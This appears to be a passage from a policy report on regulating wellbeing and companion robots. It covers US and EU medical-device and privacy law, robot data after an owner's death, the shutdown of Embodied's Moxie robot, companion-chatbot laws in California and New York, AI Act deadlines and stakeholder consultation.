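The reference to the user interface could be hard to apply to robots that use language models. A robot might tell someone that breathing exercises will treat her depression, although nobody at the company wrote or approved that sentence. It is unclear whether the company would have made a medical claim.

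The robot's body and its software also have different legal positions in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, a statute excludes software from the definition of a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The physical robot depends on the FDA's choice not to enforce its rules, which the agency could presumably reverse without new legislation. The software also depends on that choice if it makes claims that mention a disease, such as helping people live well with anxiety. The FDA adds that inclusion under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

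In Europe, selling a robot for wellbeing lets the maker avoid medical device law, but makes it very hard to rely on the medical exception to the ban on emotion recognition. A maker that wants its robot to detect depression among office staff would have to comply with medical device law and might still not qualify for the exception.

A wellbeing robot does not become a medical device just because a healthcare provider owns it, and it may not have been tested as a treatment. Someone who trusts a clinic's robot is therefore relying on the clinic's duty of confidentiality. A festival visitor in Cambridge asked whether "the same confidentiality concerns" should apply if a robot became an alternative to therapy. In the EU, the GDPR protects health data whether a clinic or a toy company holds it. In the United States, the main federal health privacy law covers healthcare providers, insurers and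 their contractors, but usually not a company that sells robots to the public.

Experts had noticed this gap years before. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (2016) describes a hypothetical woman who uses a robot in a study supervised by her doctor, then buys it to use at home. Data brokers obtain information about her condition, and an insurer uses it to refuse her a new life insurance policy. She loses protection when she becomes a customer instead of a patient, even though her illness and the robot are the same.

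### When the owner dies

Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, asks what should happen to robots, and to "all the secrets and personal data they carry", after their owners die. Clara Xi, whose surname the newspaper spells Xie, is running a participatory study with older people at the University of Manitoba because, as Xi told the paper, "We don't know the answers." The study was still under way in October 2026, so there are no findings yet to compare with the law. The question seems to have come from Xi, though the participants may change it.

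*Rules for Robots*, an earlier study by Xi and Oehlberg (2026), gives some idea of how older people might approach such questions. Xi and Oehlberg worked with six older adults in their own homes between August and December 2024. Over five sessions, participants saw a small humanoid robot and videos of other robots, including ElliQ and the Joy for All cat. They wrote short stories about robots and privacy, and made collages about how it would feel if a robot handled private information badly. Finally, they designed rules for who could get information from a robot.

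Xi and Oehlberg taught participants to consider five details of sharing information: whom the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what sort it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. Participants wanted an active part in managing the rules for sharing. They found some of their expectations hard to turn into instructions for a robot, and worried about who would be in control as they became more dependent on other people.

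The owner's permission is one of the most useful conditions, but after she dies it can be met only if she gave permission beforehand. She might let her daughter keep the recipes she dictated but not hear what she said about her divorce. The user agreement proposed in ACCOMPANY would be a sensible place to record such decisions, though some people will not want to discuss their death with whoever delivers the robot.

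Whether anyone has to follow such instructions depends on the country. The GDPR does not protect dead people's data, but member states can make their own rules. France lets people leave instructions for what happens to their data after they die. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that parents could inherit access to their dead daughter's Facebook account. Most US states let people choose who may see their accounts after they die, and an executor usually cannot read the contents of messages without the owner's prior consent. It is unclear whether a conversation with a robot counts as a message to someone under these state laws.

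No default rule would suit everybody. *From Personal Data to Digital Legacy* (2021) cites an Israeli survey about access to people's email, social media and cloud storage after death. Between 45% and 50% of respondents wanted someone to have full access, 31% to 36% wanted nobody to have any, and about a fifth preferred partial access. Opinions might differ for a robot, which may have recorded things its owner would never have put in an email.

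A robot can also record people other than its user. In another case from *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices*, a dying man has gone to bed, and his children sit in the living room discussing how to clear out his house. His robot can record sound and video. If this happened in the EU, the GDPR would stop protecting his recorded words when he died but would still protect his children's. If he owned the robot, it would normally pass to his heirs, but its memory would be much harder to divide among them.

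A robot that forgets data during use would leave less to dispute. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) treats selective forgetting as a task for a robot's whole working life, partly because old data can make it respond to a person as they used to be. Whoever retires the robot has to decide whether to delete or archive its data, and may need to support people who had become attached to the robot.

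### When the maker closes

Moxie was a robot that used play to teach children skills such as taking turns. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Families learned that the robot would stop working because it depended on the company's servers, and some posted videos of their children crying. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the closure and released OpenMoxie, a way for families to keep the robot running themselves.

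Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, harshly criticize OpenMoxie, which they say came at the last minute, lacked support and demanded too much technical skill. They showed 72 American adults a four-minute compilation of distressed children, then asked who was responsible and whether the service should have to continue.

Participants blamed the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should continue. Opponents mentioned the financial realities of a failed business, or thought that continuing might encourage an unhealthy dependence. Participants did not need to have owned a Moxie, and the researchers had chosen the clips because the children were upset. If anything, that choice makes the opposition more convincing, since watching four minutes of crying children should have pushed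 people towards keeping the service running.

The most practical suggestion was to make the robot's basic functions "not reliant on the internet or the company's servers". Another participant thought the developers could release a final update that restored some functions, and objected that someone had chosen to make the robot "more or less simulate death". Attachment was already on the experts' list, but these participants turned it into a requirement that an inspector could check before the robot went on sale by disconnecting it from the internet.

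Basic functions might be enough for some families. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with reading robots, in which 18 families kept the robot after their children had outgrown it. Those families kept charging it and gave it a place in the home.

Under EU consumer law, sellers of products with digital features must make sure that buyers receive the updates needed to keep those products working as buyers can reasonably expect. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act is due to require makers to provide security updates for at least five years in most cases. Neither law requires a company to run its servers indefinitely, and a duty to provide updates does little to help owners once the company has gone. Parents who had bought a robot from a shop might get some of their money back, but the shop could not restart the servers.

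Most families with a Moxie were in the United States, which has no general federal duty of this kind. Yang and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a right-to-repair law for companion robots. Such a law might not have helped these families unless it also covered the software on Embodied's servers. The GDPR lets people request a portable copy of data they have provided, but a copy of old conversations would do little to comfort a young child who had lost the robot.

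The rules on dead people's data are patchy, but in some places owners can decide in advance what happens to theirs. If a robot's online service shuts down, families depend on steps that only the maker could have taken beforehand, such as adding an offline mode or leaving a copy of the server software with a third party.

### Do the companion-chatbot laws cover robots?

Yang and colleagues describe new laws in California and New York as mainly addressing chatbots. That fairly describes what prompted the laws, but the definitions in both seem broad enough to include a talking robot.

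California's law, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. It excludes voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, which suggests that the law can apply to physical devices. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a lasting human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

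ElliQ starts conversations and is marketed as a companion, so it probably falls under California's law. It probably also falls under New York's if it asks unprompted questions about feelings. A robot cat that only purrs falls under neither law, even if someone becomes attached to it.

Both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They also require reminders that the user is not talking to a human, although California's general rule applies only where a reasonable person might be misled. Neither law deals with closure, so if both had been in force in 2024, Embodied could have complied and still switched Moxie off.

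### Dates still to come

Many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act's general start date, including most duties to tell people they are dealing with AI |
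| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, including emotion recognition where it is not banned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use |

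SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the transparency duties were not postponed, except that providers of older systems that generate text, sound or images had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Commission must add the AI Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, where they will cover AI with a safety function. An example is a vision system that stops a robot from running into people. Software that reads a resident's face for signs of sadness would normally remain under the AI Act, so a care robot with both may have to comply with both regulations.

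Some robots will be exempt from the high-risk duties for years. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk robot before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same design without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to launch early and change little. If a robot's language model is replaced every few months, it will be difficult to decide when an update counts as a significant change to the design.

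### Who has to be consulted?

| Rule | What it provides for affected people | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| UN disability convention, to which the EU is a party | Governments must consult disabled people closely on laws and policies that concern them | Required |
| EU directive on consulting employees | Larger employers must consult workers' representatives on major changes to how work is organised | Required |
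| GDPR impact assessment | An organisation must seek the views of people whose data it plans to use, "where appropriate" | Required, with a large loophole |
| AI Act, high-risk systems at work | Employers must tell workers before using them | Information only |
| AI Act, assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Public bodies and some companies can involve representatives of affected groups | Encouraged |
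| AI Act, voluntary codes of conduct | Codes can promote participation in design | Encouraged |
| New AI requirements for machinery | The Commission should hold "appropriate consultations", including with experts | No mention of users |
| FDA wellness guidance | Anyone can comment at any time | The FDA may not act until the next revision |

Employees are in the strongest position. In Germany, a works council elected by staff has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The council could therefore reject the robot on the third floor, or accept it on condition that nobody has to attend. That would address the fear of performing wellness much better than the AI Act does. Older people who live alone with a robot have no comparable body to bargain for them.

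The GDPR's rule is the most relevant to care homes. A home that planned to record vulnerable residents would probably have to assess the risks first, and ought to ask the residents or their representatives what they think. But the home decides whether asking is appropriate and does not have to follow their advice.

There is no evidence that any of the provisions on emotions, medical claims, data or machinery came from a consultation about wellbeing or care robots. The ban on inferring emotions at work is the closest match to something participants said. According to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, so negotiators added it later. The EU's data protection authorities had called for a broader ban in June 2021. The Cambridge study came out in September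 2025, seven months after the ban began to apply.

The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine. LIAISON's respondents wanted ISO 13482 to cover psychological effects, but the Commission proposed the regulation in April 2021, four months before LIAISON published its recommendations.

In the introduction to its July 2026 amendment, the European Union cites stakeholder consultations as a reason for making compliance easier. It also refers to stakeholders' experience when relaxing companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The text does not identify the stakeholders, though its references to burdens on small firms suggest that companies were among them. To take part, a care home resident would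 first have had to learn that a regulation on the "simplification" of harmonised rules could affect the robots in the home.
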